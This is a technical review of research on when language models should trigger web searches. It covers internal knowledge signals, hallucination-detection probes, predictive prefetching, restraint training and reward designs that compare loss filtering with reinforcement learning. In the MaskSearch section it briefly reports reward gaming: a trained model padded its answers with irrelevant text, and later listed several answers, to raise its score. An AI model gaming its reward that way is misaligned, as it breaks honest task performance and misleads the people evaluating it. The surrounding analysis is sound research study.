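The idea that models have some self-knowledge goes back at least to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022). According to *LLMs can learn self-restraint through iterative self-reflection* (Piché, Milios et al., 2025), that paper found that a model judges an answer's correctness better when it is also shown other candidate answers. This result applies to existing answers, but a well-timed search has to come before the answer.

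In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked inside Google's Gemma 2 models for a signal of whether they know an entity. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders to break down the model's internal state at each token into many features, only a few of which are active at a time, and compared how often each feature was active on the last token of known and unknown names.

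Some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones. The best of these worked for all four types of entity. One "unknown" feature was active on the made-up player Wilson Brown, the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and a made-up Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine".

To test whether such features affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues changed them in the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model, which Google had trained to decline questions when it lacks the information. On 100 questions about unknown entities, strengthening the "unknown" feature raised refusals to almost 100%, and removing it from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the "unknown" feature also made the model refuse to answer a question about a famous player, while strengthening a "known" feature made it invent an answer about Wilson Brown. The effects were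 weaker in two larger models.

This is good evidence that the signal exists and affects the model's behavior. But the model's answers do not reliably reflect it. When Ferrando and colleagues asked the model whether it was sure it knew an entity, its answers leaned toward "yes" even for unknown entities. This may help explain why asking InstructGPT whether it needed more information worked so poorly as a way to decide when to search.

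The features also show whether the model recognises a name, not whether it has learned a particular fact. A model can recognise Joe Biden without knowing the name of his first school, and most gaps in a biography of a famous person are probably of this kind.

### Detecting invented names in long texts

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained a detector on long answers that mix true and invented details. They gave several models thousands of prompts that call for names, dates and references, including requests for biographies. Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out these details in the answers and checked each by web search. A detail counted as invented if Claude found it false or could not verify it.

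The labels contain many errors. A person who checked 50 of them agreed with 84%. In passages with planted errors, the procedure caught 729 of 904 and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details. It works best when an error lies in a single name or date, but Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that many errors link real entities in a false way, such as saying that Biden attended the wrong university.

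The detector is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's internal state at one late layer and converts it to a probability:

*probability that a token belongs to an invented detail = σ(weighted sum of the internal state + constant)*

This takes almost no extra computation. A second version, the LoRA probe, also trains small additions to the model's layers, which makes the signal easier to detect but can slightly change what the model writes. Obeso and colleagues compared both versions with perplexity, token entropy and semantic entropy. For semantic entropy, the model writes ten continuations from the same point and a program measures how much they differ in meaning.

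The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B. AUC here measures how well a method separates invented details from supported ones. "Caught" is the share of invented details that a method finds when it wrongly flags 10% of the supported ones.

| Method | Long factual answers: AUC | Caught | Long medical answers: AUC | Caught | Short trivia answers: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 30% | 0.64 | 24% | 0.81 |
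| Token entropy | 0.71 | 30% | 0.65 | 24% | 0.84 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% | 0.60 | 26% | 0.81 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 65% | 0.87 | 65% | 0.95 |
| LoRA probe | 0.90 | 72% | 0.91 | 71% | 0.98 |

The probes do much better than the uncertainty measures on long answers, including medical answers they weren't trained on. The short-answer test was unusually easy because it included only questions that the model had answered correctly in all five attempts or in none, which may be why entropy seems to do better there than on long answers. In the 35-method comparison, which had no such filter, mean entropy scored between 0.62 and 0.74 on short questions, about the same as it did here on long answers.

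Labels from short questions are much easier to produce than labels from long answers but can't fully replace them. On long answers, probes trained only on trivia scored about 0.10 AUC lower than probes trained on long answers, no matter how many trivia questions were used.

A probe attached to one model found invented details in another model's text almost as well as in its own model's text, with AUCs typically within 0.02–0.04 of each other. The probe must therefore be measuring, at least in part, whether a statement looks false to the model reading it, and not only a model's awareness of its own gaps. That signal can help catch errors in written text, but it isn't available before the model has written the name, because there is no statement to read yet.

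### Before the name or on it

Obeso and colleagues score each detail by the highest value their probe gives to any of its tokens. In the training data, they label every token outside an invented detail as negative, which discourages the probe from giving high scores before the detail begins. In a phrase such as "born in 2002", it may give a high score only to the last digits.

A program could still use such a probe to trigger searches, and the model would not need to predict its errors. When the probe's score rises, the program could stop the model, delete the name, search, and have the model rewrite the phrase, much as FLARE does with a drafted sentence.

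Obeso and colleagues tried a simpler reaction: the program stops writing and declines to answer. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, Llama 3.3 70B normally attempted about 80% and got fewer than 30% of those right. Declining made the remaining answers more accurate, but meaningfully reducing false answers also eliminated about half of the correct ones. If the program searched instead, most false alarms would lead to an unnecessary search without losing a correct answer.

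Semantic entropy is the only measure in the table computed entirely from the text before the name. Its AUC of 0.71 on factual answers suggests that a model gives some warning before it writes the name, though much less than after it writes the name. Writing ten continuations at every possible point would also take a lot of computation. The comparison does not show how well a probe trained to react before the name would do.

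The evidence is more direct for short questions. The recognition features are active on a person's name, which usually comes several words before any fact about that person. Ferrando and colleagues also found a feature in an older Gemma chat model whose activation just before the answer began separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.73, excluding questions the model declined to answer. In ordinary web text, the same feature is active where something is unknown or undisclosed, such as the cause of a fire still under investigation.

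### Forecasting a search several tokens ahead

In *Predictive Prefetching for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang and Pei (2026) try to predict the need for a search before the model reaches the difficult point. Their main aim is speed. If the search starts early enough, the model can keep writing while it runs and have the result by the time it is needed.

A small network estimates the probability that entropy will rise above a set threshold within the next 10 tokens. Its inputs are Llama 3.1 8B's internal states over the last 16 tokens, the model's attention patterns, and the spread of its next-token probabilities. If the estimated probability is high, a second component can delay the search by a few tokens so that the query is more specific. For example, "The main cause of the" is too vague to search for, but a few tokens later the text might read "The main cause of the 2008 financial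 crisis". A third component then writes the query.

The training is supervised. Zhang and Pei ran questions with and without retrieval, checked the results against an answer key, and used the difference to label the high-entropy points in each answer.

The network forecast high entropy with an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.66 for a rule that uses only the current entropy. More confident forecasts also came earlier:

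| Forecast probability | Average lead | Searches that finished in time |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | 8.7 tokens | 78.3% |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 7.2 tokens | 64.7% |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 5.1 tokens | 42.1% |

The model takes about 48 milliseconds per token, so a lead of 8.7 tokens gives the search engine roughly 420 milliseconds. On HotpotQA, the system got 68.7% of answers exactly right in 5.2 seconds on average. Without the forecasting network, its accuracy fell to 65.1%. A system that stopped for each search got 69.2% right but took 9.2 seconds, and it made 86 searches per 1,000 tokens, compared with 59 for the forecasting system.

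Searching early can cause errors, though. Most of the extra errors on HotpotQA came from questions where the second search depends on the result of the first, because the system wrote the second query before it had that result. Many of the forecasts were also false alarms (38.7%), although the model later used the search results in most of those cases.

This shows that a model's uncertainty can be predicted several tokens ahead, but not that a missing fact can be. When a model is confidently wrong, entropy doesn't rise, so the method misses these errors, as FLARE does. The forecasts also worked less well outside question answering. The AUC was 0.68 on computer code and 0.67 on meeting summaries, barely better than current entropy, but rose to 0.77 and 0.75 once the system had adapted to those tasks during use.

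### Training a model to hold back

Some evidence that training can make a model act on its ignorance comes from Toolformer, which under greedy decoding tended to search on the statements it could not complete unaided. Those were short statements. Piché and colleagues tested whole biographies and accounts of historical events, using models that could not search but could write less or decline. Their reward is

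*reward = true claims − λ × false claims*

*λ = target accuracy ÷ (1 − target accuracy)*

The model earns zero if it declines to write. With a target of 80%, λ is 4, so a biography with eight true claims and two false ones also earns zero. The model should therefore write only if it expects more than 80% of its claims to be true. Unlike FactScore, this reward increases when the model adds true claims.

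The training uses no answer key. For each person or event, the model writes several versions, splits them into claims and rates how well each claim agrees with the other versions. It then writes new versions from the claims that seem most likely to be true. Piché and colleagues use the estimated rewards to train the model with either preference optimization or reinforcement learning.

The table shows the results for biographies, where Llama 2 70B checked the claims against Wikipedia. The last two columns follow from the reported rewards and numbers of claims. All counts are averages per person, including people the model declined to write about.

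| Model | Accuracy | Declined | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 45% | 1% | 6.2 | 7.3 |
| Same model, told to decline if unsure | 48% | 11% | 5.8 | 6.1 |
| After preference optimization | 86% | 52% | 5.4 | 0.7 |
| After reinforcement learning | 91% | 50% | 6.8 | 0.6 |
| Llama 2 70B, told to decline if unsure | 60% | 23% | 6.5 | 4.0 |

Telling the small model to be careful had little effect, whereas training removed over 90% of its false claims. After reinforcement learning, the number of true claims it wrote rose slightly, even though it declined to write half of the biographies. Training must therefore have used information about what the model had learned, which the instruction alone did not get it to use. The gains were smaller for historical events, where accuracy rose from 36% to just over 60%.

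Part of the improvement came from vagueness. Before training, one model gave exact but wrong dates in 1652 for the Battle of Delaware Bay. After training, it wrote only that British and American forces fought the battle during the American Revolutionary War. Vagueness is a drawback in a finished text, but it may help in deciding when to search, because a model should look up the details it has learned to leave out. Piché and colleagues did not test this.

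The models also held back mostly by declining to write a text at all. The Mistral models trained for the study declined 46% of biographies of the people with the longest Wikipedia articles, 95% for those with the shortest, and 99% for invented people. But when a model did write a biography, the number of claims it made usually depended little on how well known the person was. A model that can decide whether to write about someone may therefore still be unable to decide which of 40 facts to look up.

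The training cannot catch errors the model has firmly learned, and neither can triggers that sample several answers. On FactScore, two of the trained Llama models scored 87.6 and 93.0 without search, higher than Self-RAG did with search, largely because they declined to answer when uncertain.

### When a model chooses not to search

Shakya, Hartl and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval helps Reasoning in LLMs*, let Llama 3.1 8B search for formulas and similar problems while solving mathematics problems. They instructed the model on when to search but did not train it to decide. On MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, it searched on 38.8% and solved 63.7% of the problems on which it did not search. The same model without a search tool solved 44.2% of the whole set. Shakya and colleagues conclude that choosing not to search is a reliable sign of competence.

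That comparison exaggerates the effect because the problems the model left unsearched were easier. It searched on only 14% of the easiest problems but 60% of the hardest. The paper reports that searching helped in 25 cases and hurt in 25. By a rough calculation, the model without a search tool would have solved about 53% of the unsearched problems and 30% of the searched ones, so its choice of when to search is some evidence of which problems it can solve. Retrieved text cannot explain the remaining gap on the unsearched problems, between 53% and 63.7%, but the different instructions may.

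This is evidence that a prompted model can act on some form of self-knowledge, but it doesn't show the effect of training. Mathematics also differs from biography because a model's errors in mathematics often come from a wrong reasoning step rather than a missing fact.

### What changes in a long text

In a text with dozens of facts, the number of needless searches depends heavily on how many the model is missing. Suppose a biography contains 40 facts and a detector checks each one. The detector in the first two rows of the table flags 80% of the facts the model is missing and wrongly flags 20% of the facts it has learned. The other rows use the rates from the long factual answers above.

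| Detector | Facts missing | Searches | Needless | Gaps missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% caught, 20% false alarms | 10 | 14 | 6 | 2 |
| 80% caught, 20% false alarms | 4 | 10.4 | 7.2 | 0.8 |
| LoRA probe: 72% caught, 10% false alarms | 10 | 10.2 | 3 | 2.8 |
| LoRA probe: 72% caught, 10% false alarms | 4 | 6.5 | 3.6 | 1.1 |
| Token entropy: 30% caught, 10% false alarms | 10 | 6 | 3 | 7 |
| Token entropy: 30% caught, 10% false alarms | 4 | 4.8 | 3.6 | 2.8 |

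With the 80% detector, the share of needless searches rises from 43% to 69% when the model has fewer gaps. A detector that works well for a weak model can therefore trigger mostly needless searches for a strong one.

An 80% detector can still be useful. Suppose every search on a gap corrects the error, no search does harm, each corrected fact adds 1 point, and each search subtracts 0.1. With ten gaps, the detector scores 6.6 and searching for every fact scores 6, so the detector makes little difference. With four gaps, the detector scores about 2.2 and searching for every fact scores 0.

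The calculation assumes something has already picked out the 40 facts. A detector that runs on every token has many more chances to raise a false alarm. If the biography has 600 tokens and 40 of them begin a fact, a 1% false-alarm rate on the other 560 would add five or six searches.

Errors also carry over from one sentence to the next. Once a model has written that Biden was born in Wilmington, a false sentence about his childhood there becomes easy to predict. Entropy will probably be low in that sentence, so a confidence trigger that misses the first error may miss the later ones too. A detector should therefore learn from model-written text, as the probes of Obeso and colleagues did.

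Finally, a long text does not come with a label for each sentence. A stronger model can supply labels by checking details on the web, but this is expensive. The writing model can also compare several versions of its own text, but this misses errors it has firmly learned. In Wu and colleagues' terms, both methods measure need but not utility.

### A test on long texts

LaCy comes closest to testing all of this together. Its biographies were more accurate than those from a model that made calls at random at about the same rate. But LaCy's calls went to a larger language model, not a search engine, and the model that called at random was trained differently.

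A more decisive experiment would use one model, one search engine and one way of writing queries. The model would write several hundred biographies with a trained trigger deciding when to search, then rewrite them with the same number of searches at random points, and again at regular intervals. A further run with a search before every sentence would show how much accuracy is lost by limiting searches. Researchers would count true and false claims separately, so that a model could not do well by writing less. They would also report results separately for well-known and obscure people, because the number of gaps in the model's knowledge differs between the two groups.

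Researchers should test the trained trigger in two forms. The first would have to start the search before the model writes the fact's first token. The second could let the model write the fact, then delete it and search. If neither form left fewer false claims than searching at regular intervals, a model's self-knowledge would be of little use for timing searches, even if researchers could measure it inside the model. If only the second form did better, that would mean models can recognise an invented fact only after writing it, and developers should let them draft before they search.

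## What reinforcement learning adds to filtering by loss

Toolformer's loss filter is close to a single step of reinforcement learning with a particular reward, so it is more similar to training with Search-R1's outcome reward than it first appears. What further steps and other rewards add is still an open question.

### The filter as a reward

Suppose a search call earns a reward of 1 if its loss reduction reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise. Let *p(c)* be the probability that the model writes call *c* after the text so far, and let *R(c)* be the reward for that call. Then

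*expected reward = sum over all calls of p(c) × R(c)*

Reinforcement learning changes the model's parameters in the direction that raises this sum fastest, which is its gradient. Because the gradient of *p(c)* equals *p(c)* times the gradient of log *p(c)*,

*gradient of expected reward = sum over all calls of p(c) × R(c) × gradient of log p(c)*

This is an average over the calls the model would write. Calls with a reward of 0 drop out, which leaves

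*gradient of expected reward = share of calls that pass × average gradient of log p(c) over the calls that pass*

Fine-tuning on the calls that pass lowers −log *p(c)* for those calls, so its first step follows the same average gradient. The share of calls that pass changes only the step's length.

*Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) starts from this gradient for 0-or-1 rewards and brings pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning into one framework based on likelihood. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) sets out the objectives of both STaR, which samples answers, discards the wrong ones and fine-tunes on the rest, and REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm. Many algorithms subtract the average reward from each reward, which directly makes failed calls less probable. The subtraction reduces noise but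 does not change the average direction of the step.

### Where the match is inexact

The derivation assumes that the model being trained also proposed the calls. Toolformer's proposals came from a prompted model that had the whole passage in view. An exact policy gradient would correct for this by weighting each surviving call:

*weight = probability from the model that writes ÷ probability from the model that proposed*

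For example, suppose a page continues "Joe Biden was born in" with "1942". The proposing model's input includes the year, so it might search for it with probability, say, 0.5. The writing model, which has only the text so far, would more often search for the town, and might search for the year with probability, say, 0.05. The call would then have a weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, while Toolformer gives it full weight. The weight measures the hindsight problem discussed earlier.

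The match also holds only for the tokens of the call. Toolformer fine-tunes on the ordinary words of each passage too, which acts like a reward for not searching wherever the passage has no call.

Finally, the match holds only for the first step, because fine-tuning changes the model but continues to use calls that the original model proposed and scored.

### What practice changes

In reinforcement learning, the model tries new calls after each update. This helps because the model may learn a fact it once had to look up, which makes that call useless, and may become likely to write queries it could not write at first. A developer can get some of this benefit by repeating the filter with the updated model. Parisi and colleagues repeated a similar procedure for TALM without a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. More rounds do not always help, since Tool-Light got worse when Chen and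 colleagues ran five.

The model also practises on text it wrote itself, including its own mistakes, which web pages don't contain. If it has written that Biden was born in Wilmington, a later search can reveal the mistake, and a reward for accuracy can reinforce that search. However, most search agents learn from short questions, so experiments with them provide little evidence about how well models recover from errors in a long text.

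Reinforcement learning can also penalize useless calls. With the 0-or-1 reward above, a useless call and no call both earn 0, so the model never loses by searching. Suppose instead that a useless call costs *d*, and that a search at some point has a probability *u* of being useful. Searching is then worthwhile if

*u − d × (1 − u) > 0, or u > d ÷ (1 + d)*

The model should search only when the chance of a useful result is above 20% if the penalty is 0.25, or above 50% if the penalty is 1. The derivation covers only the reward for each call, so the right penalty depends on what a search costs and how much harm an error does.

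### What a reward for the answer changes

An outcome reward can credit a search that helps only by informing a later search. To answer "Who is the father of the father of modern experimental psychology?", a model's first search may find only the name Wilhelm Wundt, which the model needs for its second search. A loss filter would give the first search little credit if its result did not make the answer easier to predict. An outcome reward credits both searches when the final answer is right, but it gives equal credit to any useless search in the same attempt.

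Reinforcement learning also rewards a right answer regardless of how a particular web page is worded, although it can credit searches for answers that came from memory. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (*Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, 2026) found that a widely used Wikipedia collection from 2018 lacked supporting documents for 3,321 of their 9,000 training questions. Search-R1 still answered 1,697 of these correctly at least once. For 831 of them, every attempt was right, so the rewards were equal and gave no training signal. The other 866 gave a signal that may largely have reflected lucky guesses. A loss filter is less prone to this problem because it compares the model's predictions with and without the search result.

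When Zhao and colleagues added the missing documents, scores rose by two to six points, more than the differences between the training algorithms. When they trained only on questions whose documents were present in both collections, the gap almost disappeared. Comparing training signals can therefore mislead if the search engine can't return the facts the questions require.

### Rewarding each search for its information

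Between the loss filter and the outcome reward is a method from Kuaishou Technology. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *IG-Search*, score every search by how much its result raises the probability of the right answer:

*information gain = log p(right answer, given the real result) − average log p(right answer, given unrelated results)*

Each log-probability is an average over the answer's tokens. The unrelated results come from three searches for other questions in the same training batch, and they replace both the real result and the notes the model wrote after reading it. The earlier steps of the attempt stay in place, so the score measures what a search adds to what the model has already found.

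In one attempt at the psychology question, the average log-probability of "Maximilian Wundt" was −3.59 with unrelated search results and −2.07 with the real ones, a gain of 1.52. The gain from the second search was only 0.74 because the first had already returned a passage that named him.

Information gain is similar to Toolformer's loss reduction, but it is measured on the right answer instead of the next words on a web page. The main difference is that information gain uses unrelated results as a control. Toolformer's filter has no such control, so it doesn't test whether any other passage of similar length would also have lowered the loss.

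Liang and colleagues add the score to the reward for the whole attempt only on the tokens of the query. A good query can therefore become more probable even if the final answer is wrong. In an example about the winner of the 1994 Academy Award for Best Picture, every attempt failed. One searched for "1994 Academy Award Best Picture winner" and gained 1.58, and another searched for "best picture movies" and gained 0.08. Questions on which every attempt failed made up about 58% of the batch at the start of training and 10% after 200 steps, so this signal matters most early on.

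### What IG-Search gained

Liang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on Natural Questions and HotpotQA and tested them on the same seven question sets as Search-R1. With 3 billion parameters, IG-Search averaged 0.430 exact match. This was 1.6 points above MR-Search, the best rival that rewards only whole attempts, and 0.9 points above GiGPO, which compares steps taken from the same situation in different attempts. Computing the information gain lengthened a training step from 236 to 251 seconds, about 6.4%, but does not slow the finished model.

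The size of IG-Search's lead over GiGPO depends heavily on one small test, the 125-question Bamboogle. GiGPO scored 0.641 on it, while no other system in the 3-billion-parameter comparison exceeded 0.424. On the other six sets, IG-Search led GiGPO by an average of 4.7 points. Some of the scores for the other systems came from other papers, so differences in set-up may explain part of GiGPO's unusually high Bamboogle score.

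A better test of the reward is to change one part of IG-Search at a time:

| Version of IG-Search (3 billion parameters) | Average exact match |
|---|---|
| Full method | 0.430 |
| Information gain applied to every token in the attempt | 0.413 |
| Comparison with no result at all | 0.403 |
| No information-gain reward | 0.403 |
| Full-strength penalties for negative gains | 0.391 |

The information-gain reward adds 2.7 points, but a version that compared the real result with no result did no better than leaving out the reward. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the difference in length between the two texts. Toolformer's filter makes a similar comparison and may have the same problem, although it selects examples once instead of adjusting a reward throughout training.

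Full-strength penalties for bad queries pushed the average number of searches down toward 1.0 per attempt, compared with about 1.85 in the full method, and accuracy dropped below that of the version without the reward. Many queries are bad early in training, and searching less is an easy way to avoid the penalty. Liang and colleagues therefore multiply negative scores by 0.1.

They also ignore scores between −0.5 and 0.5, because information gain is unreliable when the model has already learned the answer. When asked when the Eiffel Tower was completed, the model searched sensibly and found a passage that mentioned both 1887 and the correct year, 1889. The extra year made the correct answer slightly less probable, so the score was −0.24. Ignoring small scores prevents a mistaken penalty here, but it also means that the model doesn't learn from the score to skip searches it doesn't need.

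IG-Search learned to search less on simple questions. It averaged 1.3 searches on questions that need one fact and 2.4 on those that need several, compared with 2.0 and 2.3 for AutoRefine, the system it builds on. This is evidence that it learned when to stop searching, but weaker evidence that it learned when to answer from memory, since it still averaged more than one search per simple question.

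The method needs the right answer during training. Liang and colleagues suggest that the answer most attempts produce could replace it, but they have not tested this, and long texts do not have a single answer.

### Does credit for each search beat credit for the answer?

*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (Huang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) found that adding rewards for intermediate searches improved overall results under matched training conditions. The effect depended on which reward was used and which steps received it.

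Zhao and colleagues, who found the gaps in the Wikipedia collection, reported a less favourable comparison. They trained several models on the same questions with the same search engine and varied the method of assigning credit. IGPO, an information-gain method, measures how much the probability of the right answer changes from one step to the next. Tree-GRPO compares attempts that share a beginning and then branch. The table gives average exact match in percent, with searches per question in brackets. Hermes and XML are formats for writing the calls.

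| Model and format | Outcome reward | GiGPO | IGPO | Tree-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Hermes | 49.5 (1.72) | 47.2 (1.62) | 49.1 (2.99) | 44.6 (2.07) |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Hermes | 45.2 (2.09) | 44.6 (1.58) | 33.8 (2.72) | 41.8 (2.01) |
| Qwen3-8B, XML | 42.4 (2.13) | 45.4 (1.61) | 42.9 (1.92) | 44.9 (2.08) |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, XML | 39.6 (2.11) | 41.2 (1.67) | 38.1 (2.01) | 41.3 (1.88) |
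| Qwen2.5-7B base, XML | 45.5 (1.99) | 43.5 (1.61) | 29.7 (1.00) | 40.5 (1.74) |

The plain outcome reward did best in three of the five settings. IGPO nearly matched it in the first setting but used 2.99 searches per question instead of 1.72. With the base model, IGPO did much worse and settled on one search per question. Zhao and colleagues think a weak model's probabilities are too noisy to serve as a reward. IG-Search was not part of this comparison, but it worked with an even smaller base model, so the way it compares against unrelated results, or treats negative and extreme scores, may also matter.

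The training signal affects how often a model searches, even when everything else stays the same. But every method in the table uses reinforcement learning, so comparing them can't show what reinforcement learning adds to filtering by loss.

### Rewards from ordinary text

Several groups have used ordinary text for reinforcement learning, as Toolformer uses it for filtering, but they reward reasoning instead of search. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) lets a model reason before it predicts the next token and rewards it for a correct prediction.

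Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, replace this all-or-nothing reward with a measure of how much the reasoning helps:

*reward = log p(next token, given the text and the thought) − log p(next token, given the text alone)*

The second probability comes from a copy of the model that changes more slowly. If the copy stayed fixed, the comparison would become outdated, and if it always matched the model, the difference could shrink toward zero and encourage degenerate behaviour. During training, the model samples several thoughts at the same point and learns to favour those that help most.

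Hatamizadeh and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with RLP and tested it on mathematics and science benchmarks. The model's average score rose from 30.3 to 36.0, compared with 30.9 after ordinary training on the same tokens. RLP uses more computation per token, but the paper reports that it still did better when ordinary training had 35 times as much data to match the computation. After all three models received the same further training, the RLP model averaged 42.5, the model given additional ordinary training averaged 39.9, and the original averaged 39.3.

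*Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces RLPT, a method that rewards a model for correctly predicting the next segment of text instead of a single token. The paper reports gains for Qwen3-8B-Base of 4.6% in continued pretraining and 3.4% after later training.

If a search result replaced the thought, RLP's reward would be the reduction in loss on one token. But RLP's success with reasoning doesn't show that the same reward would teach a model to search, because a thought uses what the model has already learned, whereas a search can bring in a new fact, a misleading one or the exact wording of the page. RLP also requires a thought at every position where it trains the model, so it doesn't test whether the model can learn when to skip one.

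### Methods that come close to joining the two

*MaskSearch* (Wu, Guan and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to fill gaps in Wikipedia passages by searching for the missing facts. A program makes the gaps by removing one to four names, dates, terms or numbers from each passage. The model learns either by imitating successful attempts or by reinforcement learning, and then trains on HotpotQA.

The table shows the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the model's answer, averaged across six question sets. The first two rows leave out the Wikipedia stage.

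| Training | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation on HotpotQA only | 59.2 | 64.2 | 67.3 |
| Reinforcement learning on HotpotQA only | 57.2 | 64.1 | 67.7 |
| Imitation in both stages | 65.3 | 67.0 | 69.8 |
| Reinforcement learning in both stages | 65.3 | 69.4 | 71.0 |

Training models to fill gaps in Wikipedia text helped with both imitation and reinforcement learning. Using reinforcement learning in both stages scored one to two points higher than imitation in the larger models and almost the same in the smallest. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the training signal, because the imitation examples came from stronger or specially trained models, while the reinforcement-learning attempts came from the model being trained.

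The measure also favours long answers. When Wu and colleagues used it as the reward, the model added irrelevant text to raise its score. When they penalized length, it listed several possible answers instead. They therefore based half of the final reward on another model's judgment of whether the answer was right, and half on its format.

They also tried removing the names and terms with the highest loss instead of choosing them at random. This helped on one question set but seemed to hurt on two others. Starting with one gap per passage and gradually adding more worked better, so the hardest facts are not necessarily the best ones to train on.

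MaskSearch uses reinforcement learning to train a model to search while filling gaps in ordinary text, but its reward is not prediction loss. It also does not teach the model when to search, because the gap already marks where a fact is missing. The model can read the text on both sides of the gap, whereas a model writing a new biography would have only the text before it.

*Cycle-Consistent Search* (2026) uses another method that doesn't require correct answers. It rewards a search if a model can reconstruct the original question from the retrieved information and an outline of the attempt. The paper reports results comparable to those of methods that use correct answers. But a page about Biden's birth could help reconstruct a question about his birthplace even if the searching model had already learned the town, so the reward doesn't distinguish whether a search was needed.

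None of these methods rewards a search for lowering prediction loss on ordinary text. Such a reward could combine Toolformer's filter with the comparison from IG-Search:

*reward = log p(next words, given the query and real result) − log p(next words, given the query and an unrelated result) − cost of the search*

With reinforcement learning, the model would write each query from the preceding text alone, without the benefit of hindsight, and would try new queries after every update. Training could also penalize useless searches. The reward would still depend on the wording of the training page, so the model might learn to retrieve copies of that page instead of facts it lacks.

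### Does reward teach restraint?

The IKEA system showed that a reward can reduce searching if it includes a term for that purpose. It is harder to establish whether models learn to limit their searches without such a term. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, a study from Apple and Duke University, tested already trained models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. The unanswerable questions concern unknown facts, leave out necessary information or contain a false assumption. For example, "How many eggs do tigers lay?" assumes that tigers lay eggs.

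Across nine models, search raised the share of answerable questions that the models got right from 55.5% to 68.8%. It lowered the share of unanswerable questions on which they correctly declined to give an answer from 54.7% to 47.7%. One small model, Hermes3-3B, accounts for most of this decline, as its score fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. For the other eight, the scores in the paper give an average fall of only about 2.5 points. (The paper's average of 54.7% also seems slightly too high, because the nine scores average 53.6%.)

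The study measures cost with a formula based on typical prices:

*cost per correct response = (tokens written + 0.25 × tokens read + 500 × searches) ÷ correct responses*

OpenAI's o4-mini can use different amounts of reasoning on the same question:

| Reasoning effort | Right answers | Correctly declined | Cost per correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 74.1% | 46.6% | 517 |
| Medium | 74.3% | 46.2% | 1,003 |
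| High | 74.6% | 45.4% | 1,492 |

High effort cost almost three times as much as low effort and barely changed the results. The extra cost may not come from searching, because the formula also counts reasoning. Without search, the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B cost 1,118 per correct response and the ordinary version 281. Adding search raised the cost by 174 for the reasoning version and by 530 for the ordinary one.

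Developers often use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, but the table can't show whether it makes them search too much, because the levels of effort all belong to one trained model. Comparing o4-mini with GPT-4o-mini wouldn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning either, because the two commercial models may also differ in training data, size and fine-tuning. A model that isn't sold as a reasoning model may also have had some reinforcement learning.

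Search results strongly affect whether a model declines an unanswerable question. The six models that the study examined more closely declined only 16–20% of such questions when the results contained only misleading support for an answer, but 89–99% when all the relevant evidence indicated that the question had no answer. A model may therefore fail because it relies on a misleading page, even if searching was reasonable.

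Telling the six models that declining was acceptable raised the share of unanswerable questions they declined from 50.2% to 60.2%, while correct answers fell from 71.4% to 69.9%. This change required no training, so some of the models' lack of restraint comes from how developers prompt them.

### The comparison that is missing

To isolate what reinforcement learning adds, researchers would start every run from the same model and use the same biographies and search engine. They would first check that the search engine can return the necessary facts. In every run, the model would propose calls from the preceding text alone, and it would get the same number of practice searches. Only the training signal would change:

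| Run | Training signal | What a gain over the previous run would show |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep calls at random | – |
| 2 | Keep calls that pass the loss filter, all from the original model | Filtering helps |
| 3 | Apply the same filter as a 0-or-1 reward, with new calls after every update | Repeated practice helps |
| 4 | Add a small penalty for useless calls | The penalty helps |
| 5 | Reward true claims and penalize false ones in the finished text, with the same cost per search | Rewarding accuracy on the model's own text helps |

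Each run changes one thing except the last, which changes two because the page's next words no longer fit once the model writes its own continuation.

Each trained model would write biographies of new people, and researchers would score the biographies as in the long-text test proposed earlier. They would run the test with and without a fixed number of searches, and include invented people to see whether a model declines to write when there is nothing to find. If the third run did no better than the second, repeated practice would add little to a loss filter. If only the fifth run reduced false claims, ordinary text alone would not be enough, and developers would need to check facts during training.
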